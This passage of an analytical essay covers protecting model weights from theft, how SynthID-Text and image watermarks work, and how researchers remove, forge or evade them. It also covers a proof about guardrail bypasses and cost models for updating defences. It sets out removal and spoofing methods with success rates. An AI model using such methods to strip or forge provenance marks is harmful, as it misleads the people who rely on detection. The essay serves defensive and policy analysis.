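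Brundage replies that developers don't have to protect everything. An employee can leave with an idea for a better training method in their head, so he expects protecting most such secrets to cost too much. Weights are easier to protect because the files are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even for research. He wants developers to keep them in something like a vault, with narrow, closely watched channels for questions and answers. Several people would have to approve any transfer, and guards would protect the building. The aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it.

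He also argues that governments and companies can share the cost by paying for confidential computing and publishing secure designs. He cites nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys as evidence that valuable things can be well protected and still usable.

The comparison with keys is only partly convincing. A key is tiny, and a single sealed device can do everything that requires it. A leading model runs on thousands of processors, with complicated software that engineers keep changing, so attackers have many more places to target. But Brundage's main point still holds, because engineers can change most of that software without being able to copy the whole file.

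Brundage's proposal depends on whether the channels can stay narrow enough while the model serves its customers, and whether staff can work at a reasonable speed without direct access. The figures for outgoing data suggest that narrow channels are realistic for a model with few users, but much harder for a mass-market chatbot. Anthropic's prototypes are modest evidence that staff can work fast enough, since within about five months the company went from doubting isolated networks to planning to use them. Data on how much the prototypes slowed its staff would be more informative.

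Some people think developers should aim higher than SL4, the level Anthropic recommends. A reply to *The checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety will involve, points out that SL4 would stop a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones. If a model could transform the balance of power, stealing it would surely be a top priority. SL4 would still be a large improvement, since it would stop most attempts by most states.

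A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* accepts that very strong security could encourage an AI race by making it safer to take part in, but thinks that preventing theft is probably good on balance. Theft could also make a race worse, by giving another competitor a leading model. Ladish adds that anyone willing to steal a model is unlikely to be especially careful with it.

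## Text watermarks in SynthID-Text and Claude

A developer cannot filter or withdraw an answer after a user has copied it out of a chatbot, but a detector should still be able to find the answer's watermark. Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. Both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. European law now requires a watermark, although Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes it.

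### Choosing words by tournament

A language model writes one token, roughly one word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities but replaces the source of the randomness. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows the digits can check the moves afterwards.

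*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each word. A program first combines the secret key with the last four words to produce a seed, a number that fixes the "random" values for that position. It uses the seed to give every word in the model's vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, with equal chance, for each round of a knockout tournament. The program then draws candidates from the model's usual distribution and pairs them up. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round goes through, and the program breaks ties at random.

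Suppose the text so far is "This morning the train was", and the model gives "late" a probability of 50%, "delayed" 30% and "slow" 20%. For a two-round tournament the program draws four candidates, say "late", "delayed", "slow" and "late" again. The key and the preceding words happen to produce these scores:

| Word | First-round score | Second-round score |
|---|---|---|
| late | 0 | 1 |
| delayed | 1 | 0 |
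| slow | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "delayed" beats one "late" and "slow" beats the other "late". In the final, "slow" beats "delayed" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "slow". With another key or different preceding text, the scores would change and "late" might win. Averaged over all keys, each word wins with exactly the probability the model gave it.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates for every word. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), a study of attacks on watermarks, notes that a common open-source version finds the winner without drawing them all. Running 30 rounds slowed a small Google model by 0.57%. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users rated them good or bad.

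The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. For each word, it recalculates the seed from the four words before it and looks up that word's scores. It then averages the scores over all *T* words and *m* rounds:

Score = (1 / *mT*) Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₗ* *gₗ*(*xₜ*, *rₜ*),

where *gₗ*(*xₜ*, *rₜ*) is the score of word *xₜ* in round *l* under seed *rₜ*. A person writing without the key picks words that score 0 or 1 equally often, so unmarked text averages about 0.5. The tournament favours words that score 1, so marked text averages more. In the example, "slow" contributes two scores of 1.

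### Text that leaves little choice

The tournament leaves a trace only when different words compete. When two different words meet, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is three in four, so the winner scores 0.75 on average. When a word meets itself, the winner scores 0.5 on average, the same as unmarked text. If *c* is the chance that two draws produce the same word, the average first-round score is therefore

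0.5 + (1 − *c*) / 4.

In the train example, *c* is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the average score is 0.655. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99% and one other word the remaining 1%, *c* is about 0.98 and the average score is 0.505, so that position gives the detector almost no evidence.

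This is why factual passages carry little signal. Code also carries little, because changing one term may break a program, though comments allow more choice of words. When Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, nearly all the words are the writer's, so the mark can exist only in the corrections. Short passages carry little signal because they contain few words to score.

The mark may also weaken without any attack. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, which gives the tournament fewer likely words to choose from. A developer who used the same method for years could find that each new model produced a weaker mark.

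### How editing weakens the mark

An editor who replaces a word destroys that word's scores. The next four words also lose theirs, because the detector calculates the wrong seeds for them. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes this effect on later words in an older watermark that also takes its seeds from the preceding words.

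If an editor replaces one word in six at random, a word still counts toward detecting the watermark only if it and the four words before it all survive, which happens with probability (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. Rewriting a single block that makes up a sixth of the text would do much less damage, because most of the other words would keep their context.

To see what losing 60% of the signal does to detection, it helps to put the score on a standard scale. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a rival watermark, uses

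*Z* = (*S* − *Nμ*₀) / (*σ*₀√*N*),

where *S* is the total score of *N* words, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one word's score in unmarked text. If marked words score *d* more than unmarked ones on average, the top of the fraction grows as *Nd* and the average *Z* is *d*√*N* / *σ*₀. Confidence therefore grows with the square root of the length.

If 40% of the signal survives, *d* becomes 0.4*d*. To get the same average *Z* from a text of length *N*′,

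0.4*d*√*N*′ = *d*√*N*, so *N*′ = *N* / 0.4² = 6.25*N*.

A detector that needed 200 words before editing now needs 1,250 words edited to the same degree. Often no more text is available. If the average *Z* for texts of a given length was 5 before editing, it falls to 2. With the threshold at 2.33, which gives 1% false positives, the detector would have caught over 99% of these texts before editing but catches only about 37% afterwards.

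The calculation assumes that the scores of different words are independent. Repetition breaks this assumption, because the same five words in a row always get the same final score. If every passage in the 1,250 words appeared twice, the text would contain only about 625 words' worth of evidence. Some detectors therefore skip repeated contexts.

### Removing, learning and forging the mark

Attackers may want to remove the watermark from a text, forge it (spoofing), or learn the pattern behind it. They can remove the watermark without knowing the key. To learn the pattern, an attacker collects many watermarked outputs and works out which words the watermark favours in which contexts. This does no harm by itself, but it makes removal and spoofing easier.

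Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that whether the text is still AI-generated is then debatable. That is fair if a person rewrote the text, but if another model did, the text is still entirely AI-generated and no longer carries Claude's mark.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested ways to remove SynthID-Text and five other watermarks. They used three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters and set each detector to a target false-positive rate of 1%. An attack counted as successful only if it removed the mark and an automated judge still rated the text acceptable. In the main test, where the models continued passages of web text, the most successful attack against all six watermarks was rewriting the text with an ordinary language model. Its lead over more specialised attacks was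 widest on SynthID-Text, which suggests that removing this mark doesn't take an expert.

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, a developer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, according to CREATe, a university research centre. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) examined a removal tool by the same developer and concluded that it amounts to ordinary rephrasing by a commercial model.

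The evidence on learning and forging is more mixed, and much of it concerns other watermarks:

| Study | Watermark tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) | SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B | Queries alone revealed that the model had a watermark |
| *DITTO* (2025) | SynthID-Text, on one set of prompts | "Highly effective" spoofing through distillation |
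| Li and colleagues | KGW, which favours a secret "green list" of words | The detector accepted 98–100% of forgeries by one method, and 47–64% were also of acceptable quality |
| Milis and colleagues | TextSeal | Forgery worked on most texts with seeds from two preceding words, but on at most 3% with seeds from three |

The first result shows only that outsiders can detect a watermark, which is much easier than copying it. The KGW figures don't apply to SynthID-Text, because they come from a method that recovers a green list, which SynthID-Text doesn't have.

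The TextSeal result suggests that longer contexts make a pattern harder to learn, presumably because an attacker sees each context less often. But they also make the watermark more fragile. With seeds from two words instead of four, replacing one word in six would leave (5/6)³, or 58%, of the signal. Dathathri and colleagues use four words, which favours protection against forgery. That protection shouldn't be relied on too much, because spoofing through distillation worked on SynthID-Text itself. Anthropic hasn't published its settings, so outsiders can't tell how closely any of these tests matches Claude's watermark.

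Some forgeries don't require learning anything about how the watermark works. An attacker can change a few words in a genuine Claude text so that it says something defamatory, and most of the mark survives. Making a watermark more resistant to editing makes this kind of forgery easier. An attacker can also have Claude translate someone else's article, which puts a genuine mark on every sentence because Claude chose the words.

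Honest users can produce the same misleading result. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could add an AI watermark to their own drafts by having Claude clean up or translate them. The detector would correctly show that Claude processed the text, but a reader might wrongly conclude that Claude wrote it.

### Who may use the detector

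A watermark is of little use to a teacher or an editor who can't check for it. But a public detector also lets attackers keep changing a text until they get the result they want. Milis and colleagues measured how much this access helps attackers. They marked 1,000 answers, averaging 360 tokens, with Gumbel-max, an older method that also changes only the source of the randomness. They started the forgeries from answers written by people, and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%.

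| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every word | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

Publishing a watermark detector's word-by-word scores would be reckless, particularly because it would make forgery practical. A yes-or-no answer reveals far less. Someone removing the watermark can use it to learn when to stop, and so change less of the text, but forgery still succeeds only by chance. Each attempt also requires a query, and the developer can limit queries.

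*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Google's detectors gave yes-or-no answers without confidence scores, so the paper's researchers couldn't measure how well the deployed marks withstood changes. They tested the open version of SynthID-Text instead.

Milis and colleagues also propose a two-key compromise. For each word, the model uses one of the two keys at random. The developer publishes a detector for the first key and keeps the second secret. An attacker who follows the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one, so the developer can treat the imbalance as a sign of tampering. When they applied this to SynthID-Text, attackers who rephrased texts using the public detector's scores fooled the full check less often than those who rephrased blindly. Attackers who made small word changes still did better with the scores than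 without them.

Their conclusion that the remaining risk is "real but bounded" is a little optimistic. In the main experiments, on TextSeal, a careful attacker who knew about the second check and saw the public key's scores got up to 44.7% of forgeries past both checks. When the public detector gave only a verdict rather than scores, even careful attackers did about as well as those with no detector.

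Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Eligible organisations include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, as well as businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Restricting access keeps the detector away from most forgers, but does little to prevent watermark removal, since rephrasing the text usually removes the watermark without the help of a detector. Restricted access also forces outsiders to trust Anthropic's verdict.

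Wider access also creates a problem that doesn't depend on attackers. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that false flags can outnumber correct ones when marked text is rare, as can happen with jailbreaks. In its example of a million documents, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 900 correct flags and 999 false ones. A public yes-or-no detector with limits on queries would probably do more good than harm, but only if it refuses very short texts and people don't treat a flag as proof.

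### Changing the key

If an attacker has learned the pattern of one key, the developer can switch to another, and the attacker has to start again. Changing the key often enough may prevent attackers from collecting the outputs they need to learn it. Changing keys doesn't protect against rephrasing, which works equally well under any key.

The cost arises when someone checks old text, because the detector has to try every key the developer has ever used, and each one is another chance of a false positive. A developer that changed its key every three months would have 20 after five years. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others, the combined rate is

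1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

In Phan and colleagues' example, the false flags would rise from 999 to about 19,800, and only about one flag in 23 would be correct.

The developer can bring the combined rate back to 0.1% by allowing each key only 0.005%. This raises the threshold for *Z* from 3.09 to 3.89. Catching 90% of marked texts still requires an average *Z* 1.28 above the threshold, so the average has to rise from 4.37 to 5.17. By the square-root rule, the detector then needs (5.17 / 4.37)², or about 1.4 times as much text. Many short articles would be too short to detect at that rate, though long ones would still have enough text.

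If the checker knows when the model wrote the text, the detector can try only the key in use at the time. The date would also help if a key leaked, because the detector could accept that key only for texts shown to have existed before the leak. But most copied text has no reliable date, and a forger would give a false one.

### Article 50 and a mark that stops working

Anthropic says it adopted watermarking to comply with the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that AI-generated content is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* reports that the requirement applies wherever marking is technically feasible, and that violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,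 whichever is higher.

In July, Anthropic and about 190 others signed the accompanying Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* explains that the code is voluntary but the duty in Article 50 is law. Signatories are presumed to comply. New models have to mark their output from launch, while those already on the market had until 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region, and users can't switch it off.

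Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters whenever it judged that they blocked too much, but the law limits its choices when a text watermark weakens. It can withdraw from the code, but it would still have to meet Article 50 another way. Keeping a mark that no detector can find would also be legally risky, since the law requires the content to be detectable. If SynthID-Text failed completely, the law's wording would give Anthropic a strong reason to replace it. Anthropic could lawfully drop text marks only if it could show that no feasible method was left.

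That would be hard to show, because a mark can fail against anyone who tries to remove it and still work on text that people copy unchanged. A regulator could reasonably say that marking such text remains feasible and useful. The developer would then have to maintain a mark that identifies careless and honest users but few who are determined to avoid it. This takes the developer little computing, and the greater burden falls on people whose own work carries a mark because they had Claude translate it.

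There may also be better watermarking methods to switch to. Watermarks that depend on the meaning of sentences should survive rewording more easily, though Diaa and colleagues removed each of four such watermarks from 33–48% of documents while preserving at least 90% of the content. The strongest comparable attack removed their redesigned watermark from only 10.8% of documents, but the redesign reduced text quality somewhat. The detector had a 5% false-positive rate in these tests, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone.

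OpenAI may test how much discretion the law allows. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had signed the same code but was holding off on marking ChatGPT's text, citing false positives and competitive risk. If regulators accept those reasons, Anthropic could cite them to stop marking Claude's text.

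## Image watermarks and attempts to remove them

Images have more room for a watermark than text does. A 512-by-512 image has over 260,000 pixels, and software can change each of them slightly without anyone noticing. Google's image watermark survives ordinary editing very well, but researchers trying to remove it have often succeeded, and Google can't put a better mark on images already online.

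### How SynthID-Image marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated images. One neural network, the encoder, takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. A second network, the decoder, scores how likely any given image is to contain the mark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same mark for every image generator and doesn't need a separate decoder for each.

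Google trains the two networks together. In simplified form, training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that keep the average of

*ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked)

as low as possible, while *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*. Here *x* is an image, *τ* is a random edit such as a crop or a filter, and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong verdict. The condition limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image to *ε*.

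Raising *ε* lets the encoder add a stronger mark, which survives harsher edits but is easier to see. The mark carries a payload, a short hidden message that can identify, for example, which company's service made the image. A longer message is harder to recover intact. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, hides 136 bits. After the harshest edits in Google's tests, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, the whole message would survive with probability 0.9807¹³⁶, or about 7%, compared with 54% for a 32-bit message. Errors probably cluster in the worst-damaged images, so the whole message would survive more often than that. Even so, a developer may use some of the bits to repeat part of the message, to make it easier to recover.

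A watermark that is invisible in a photograph of a forest may be visible on a simple image such as a plain logo, so Google can choose to leave simple images unmarked.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday edits, including rotation, compression and added text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of marked images after the harshest version of each edit. The best of seven rival watermarks detected 83.37%. People who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked images found that SynthID-O added the fewest. StegaStamp, an older method, shows the trade-off between robustness and image quality, since it survived added noise perfectly but produced the most visible flaws. These are Google's own results, for the partner version of its system.

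### Attacks at scale and attacks on one image

The training formula averages over random edits, whereas an attacker looks for one edit that works. A developer could train against the worst edit instead, but Gowal and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved. They consider perfect security impossible and mainly aim to make attacks "computationally infeasible at scale" for outsiders, who can use the service but can't inspect the two networks. They think it is much harder to stop a determined attacker who has full access to the networks. Google DeepMind (2023) had already acknowledged at launch that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

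Making watermark removal expensive at scale does little to prevent a single fake. If removing the mark cost $5 of computing per image, someone who wanted to flood social media with a million unmarked images would have to pay $5 million and would probably give up. But removing it from one convincing fake of a politician would cost only $5, and that image might do more harm than the million.

Many people who spread fakes probably don't try to remove the watermark. In July 2026 a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was out of public view. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms.

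### UnMarker and re-watermarking

University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, a watermark removal tool. It looks for unusual patterns in how brightness varies across an image and disrupts them. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works, have access to a detector, or know whether the image has a mark. In tests, it worked more than half the time on images from different AI models, including images marked with SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The university says people can't see the changes.

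"More than half" is only a minimum, so it doesn't show how often the tool fails or by itself establish the university's claim that any AI image watermark can be removed. Even a tool that failed half the time would be useful to an attacker, who can make several versions of the same fake. If each version had an independent 50% chance of losing its watermark, at least one of four would lose it about 94% of the time. The attacker would need a detector to find that version, and Google released its detector worldwide on 7 October, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026).

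In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tried the simpler attack of adding a second watermark on top of the first. They tested six watermarks as attacks against eight published schemes on two image collections, for 96 combinations. For schemes that mark a finished image, the most damaging attack was usually to apply the same scheme again. For the two schemes that embed the mark while generating the image, it was to apply a scheme called ZoDiac.

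An attacker may not know which scheme marked an image, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify it from the image alone. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time on one image collection and 87.8% on the other. The table shows the results on the second collection when the classifier's output determined the attack and the detectors had a 1% false-positive rate.

| Original watermark | Images still detected | Message bits read correctly (50% is chance) |
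|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 53.5% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| Tree-Ring | 28.0% | Carries no message |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% | Carries no message |
| WAM | 86.2% | 70.7% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 74.9% |

After re-watermarking, the WAM and RoSteALS detectors still found a mark in most images, but too many bits of the message were wrong to tell whose it was. Bulychev and colleagues write that re-watermarking reliably suppresses the original signal, but for these two watermarks that is true only of the message. A newspaper that only wants to know whether AI made a picture could still use either watermark in most cases.

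On a score combining eight measures of image quality, re-watermarking did less than half as much damage to images marked after generation as the strongest older attacks, which use another model to recreate the picture. But it wasn't always the best choice. One of the older attacks left only 1.4% of WAM images detectable and did no more damage. Surviving one attack is therefore poor evidence that a watermark will survive another.

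The researchers did not test SynthID. They could run the encoders of the eight schemes they tested, but Google shares SynthID's encoder only with its partners, so these results are more worrying for published watermarks than for SynthID.

### The reverse-engineering claim of April 2026

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark. Weatherbed (2026) reports in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that the developer said he had shown how to strip the watermark from AI images and insert it into other pictures. Weatherbed's verdict was "Kind of, but not really," while Google said the claim was untrue.

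Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* reports that the tool's developer admitted he hadn't erased the watermark, but had disrupted the decoder enough that it no longer gave a definite answer. A Google spokesperson said it was wrong to say the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks. Both statements could be true, since a tool can sometimes disrupt the decoder without systematically removing watermarks.

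A watermark that the decoder fails to read is about as useless to someone checking a suspicious picture as one that has been removed. The difference matters a great deal to Google, because no decoder can recover a signal that is gone. If the signal is still in the image, an improved decoder may be able to read it, even if someone altered the picture before the improvement.

The developer's admission leaves open whether he could spoof the mark on other pictures. Google trains the encoder to tie each mark to its image, so a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work on another.

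Independent evidence since April suggests that SynthID can be removed, though not necessarily by this developer's method. *MarkNull* (2026), an August study of removal attacks, tested 20 images made by Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini to check for the mark. SynthID withstood one attack but suffered what the study calls a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. With only 20 images, even an attack that succeeded on every one could have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

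Gemini's results were also unreliable for part of the year. Lead Stories (2026) found that when users checked several files in one chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. If the researchers checked several images per chat before then, they could have overestimated or underestimated how often the attacks worked.

Together with the UnMarker result, this makes it likely that skilled researchers can remove SynthID from individual images. Neither study shows that anyone can cheaply remove it from millions of images, which is what Google set out to prevent.

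### One watermark on many companies' images

Other companies have adopted Google's mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) confirms that on 19 May the company announced SynthID for images made with ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It added audio in July. In August OpenAI was still holding off on marking text, but on 5 October it said it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту* also lists Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as users, with Apple to follow.

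The number of watermarked images has grown quickly. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gives an earlier count of over 20 billion pieces of content. In May 2026, Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reported Google's figure of more than 100 billion images and videos, and UNIAN reported more than 180 billion in October.

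A watermark shared by several services is a more rewarding target. Suppose a removal method costs $200,000 to develop, and unmarked images from each of four services are worth $100,000 to the attacker. Attacking a watermark used by only one service would lose the attacker $100,000, but if all four share a watermark and the method works on all of them, the attacker spends $200,000 to get images worth $400,000. The method might not work equally well on every service, because Google's partners may use different versions of SynthID.

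Wide adoption also makes the mark harder to avoid. When only Google used SynthID, a forger could use another company's generator. As more of the best image generators adopt it, forgers have more reason to remove the mark, although they can still run an open-weight generator that doesn't add one. Partners can also see images before and after marking. Gowal and colleagues say such pairs make attacks significantly easier, so Google now depends partly on its partners' security.

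Sharing one watermark still seems worthwhile. A journalist can check an image with one detector instead of a dozen, and Google can improve the decoder for everyone. But SynthID will probably attract more capable attackers than it did in 2023.

Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, also reports that since August users have been able to remove Google's visible label while SynthID stays in the image, which makes the invisible mark more important. The change does little to help determined forgers, since software can already erase visible marks, but people who don't think to check an image lose the only warning they had.

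### Repairing a broken mark

Google can update the decoder whenever it likes, but a new encoder marks only new images. Google can't replace the old mark on copies that people have saved or reposted. Between the May and October counts, SynthID marked roughly 570 million images and videos a day. At that rate, if attackers broke the current mark and Google took a month to replace the encoder, another 17 billion would carry the broken mark. Gowal and colleagues therefore put more weight on threats that they have to address in the encoder. Google also has to keep detecting every old version, and each adds another chance of a false positive, as old keys do for text.

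A developer can also store a fingerprint of each image when it is made, which is a compact numerical description that stays similar after editing. The developer can then search for a match even if someone has removed the watermark. Fingerprints also help against forgery, because the developer can require both a valid watermark and a matching fingerprint before saying that it made an image.

Fingerprints have to be stored in advance, and false matches increase with the size of the database. Suppose any two unrelated images have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching. Against 180 billion fingerprints, the chance that an unrelated photograph matches at least one is

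1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(1.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16%.

It is about 1.7% against one month's 17 billion. Deleting old fingerprints limits false matches, but the developer can then no longer use them to recognise old images.

Signed metadata works even if the watermark is broken. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a record to a file. The record can describe which tool made the file and when. A cryptographic signature confirms who issued the record and reveals any later changes to it. Without the signing key, nobody can forge a valid record in the developer's name.

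However, OpenAI says that uploading an image, resizing it, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can remove or break the metadata. It therefore also uses the SynthID watermark, which is more likely to survive such handling. The combination protects well against accidental loss but less well against a forger, who can take a screenshot and then attack the watermark. OpenAI's checking tool therefore draws no conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

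Signatures may be more useful on genuine photographs than on AI images. A forger wants to remove the signature from an AI image, but a news agency has good reason to keep the one on its photograph and can produce the signed original if someone adds a false AI watermark to a copy.

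## How much to spend, how often to update and when to stop

Attackers eventually got past most of the filters, safeguards and watermarks that researchers tested. A scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. If he is right, developers can't aim for a perfect defence and have to decide how difficult to make attacks, how often to update a control, and when to stop using it.

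### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a journal published in May 2026, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
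2. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore need a program longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could always confirm this when it was true. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt that the checker confirms needs more than *n* bits.
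4. The search program is itself short. Only the number *n* in it changes, and writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, a program much shorter than *n* bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs a longer one. This is a contradiction, so there must be true statements of this kind that the checker can't confirm.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrail doesn't follow from the four steps. The checker can't confirm how long a program has to be to print a certain prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter that blocked everything would stop every forbidden prompt, though it would also make the model useless.

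Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so the paper also gives a finite version of the proof. One of its two cases has a further problem, because it counts the checker's failure to confirm a false statement about program length as a success for the theorem, even though a checker that doesn't confirm a false statement is working correctly.

The conclusion is probably still true of any filter that people would want to use. Vassilev gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A filter that checks only the words must allow the request from all three or block it from all three, so it will sometimes be wrong. This ambiguity and the AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it had tested by the end of 2025 together support his conclusion better than the theorem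 does.

### Why the cost of a bypass matters more than its existence

Even a flawless proof that a bypass exists would not show how hard it is to find. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the model that the AI Security Institute broke in 10 minutes and the one it needed over seven hours to break.

Vassilev accepts this, and notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method of attack. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he said the goal was to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and design their systems to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Updating helps because a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones, forcing attackers to search again.

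Majumdar and Chavan (2026) point out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that the theorem concerns a fixed defence. If the list of possible attacks is endless and the developer blocks one more each week, some attacks will always remain, but the developer will eventually block any particular one.

If the list is finite, the developer can finish it. Let *N* be the number of attacks, and suppose that in each round of testing the developer has at least a probability *ε* of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair works and lasts, the probability that any attack remains after *t* rounds is at most

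*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*.

With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, this falls below 1% after 225 rounds.

Developers can block every attack with far fewer tests if each repair also blocks related attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each test hits one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that the test found, the developer needs about 7,485 tests on average to block them all. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, the developer needs about 29 tests on average. In practice, repairs may not generalise this well. When Sangfor retrained its guardrail on one threat, the guardrail barely improved at detecting the next.

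A later update can undo a repair. Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest testing every new version on a growing collection of past attacks, which it must block, and of harmless requests, which it must allow.

### How often to update

Constant updating is expensive, so a developer has to balance the cost of each update against the losses that build up while it waits. Suppose an update costs *K*. Losses from attacks are zero just after an update, and the monthly loss then grows by *λ* each month. After *t* months, the developer is losing *λt* a month. If it updates every *T* months, it loses *λT*²/2 between updates, which averages *λT*/2 a month. Adding the cost of the updates gives an average monthly cost of

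*K*/*T* + *λT*/2.

This is lowest where its slope, −*K*/*T*² + *λ*/2, is zero, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*K*/*λ*),

and the average monthly cost at that interval is √(2*Kλ*).

For example, if an update costs $200,000 and the monthly loss grows by $100,000 each month, the best interval between updates is √4, or two months.

| Months between updates | Updates, per month | Losses, per month | Total, per month |
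|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400,000 | $25,000 | $425,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $400,000 | $425,000 |

If attackers learn four times as fast, *λ* rises to $400,000, the best interval falls to one month and the minimum cost doubles to $400,000 a month. If updates instead cost a quarter as much, the best interval also falls to one month, but the minimum cost halves to $100,000 a month.

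The developer doesn't need to know *λ* precisely. If it overestimates or underestimates *λ* by a factor of four, it will update twice or half as often as it should, but pay only 25% more than the minimum.

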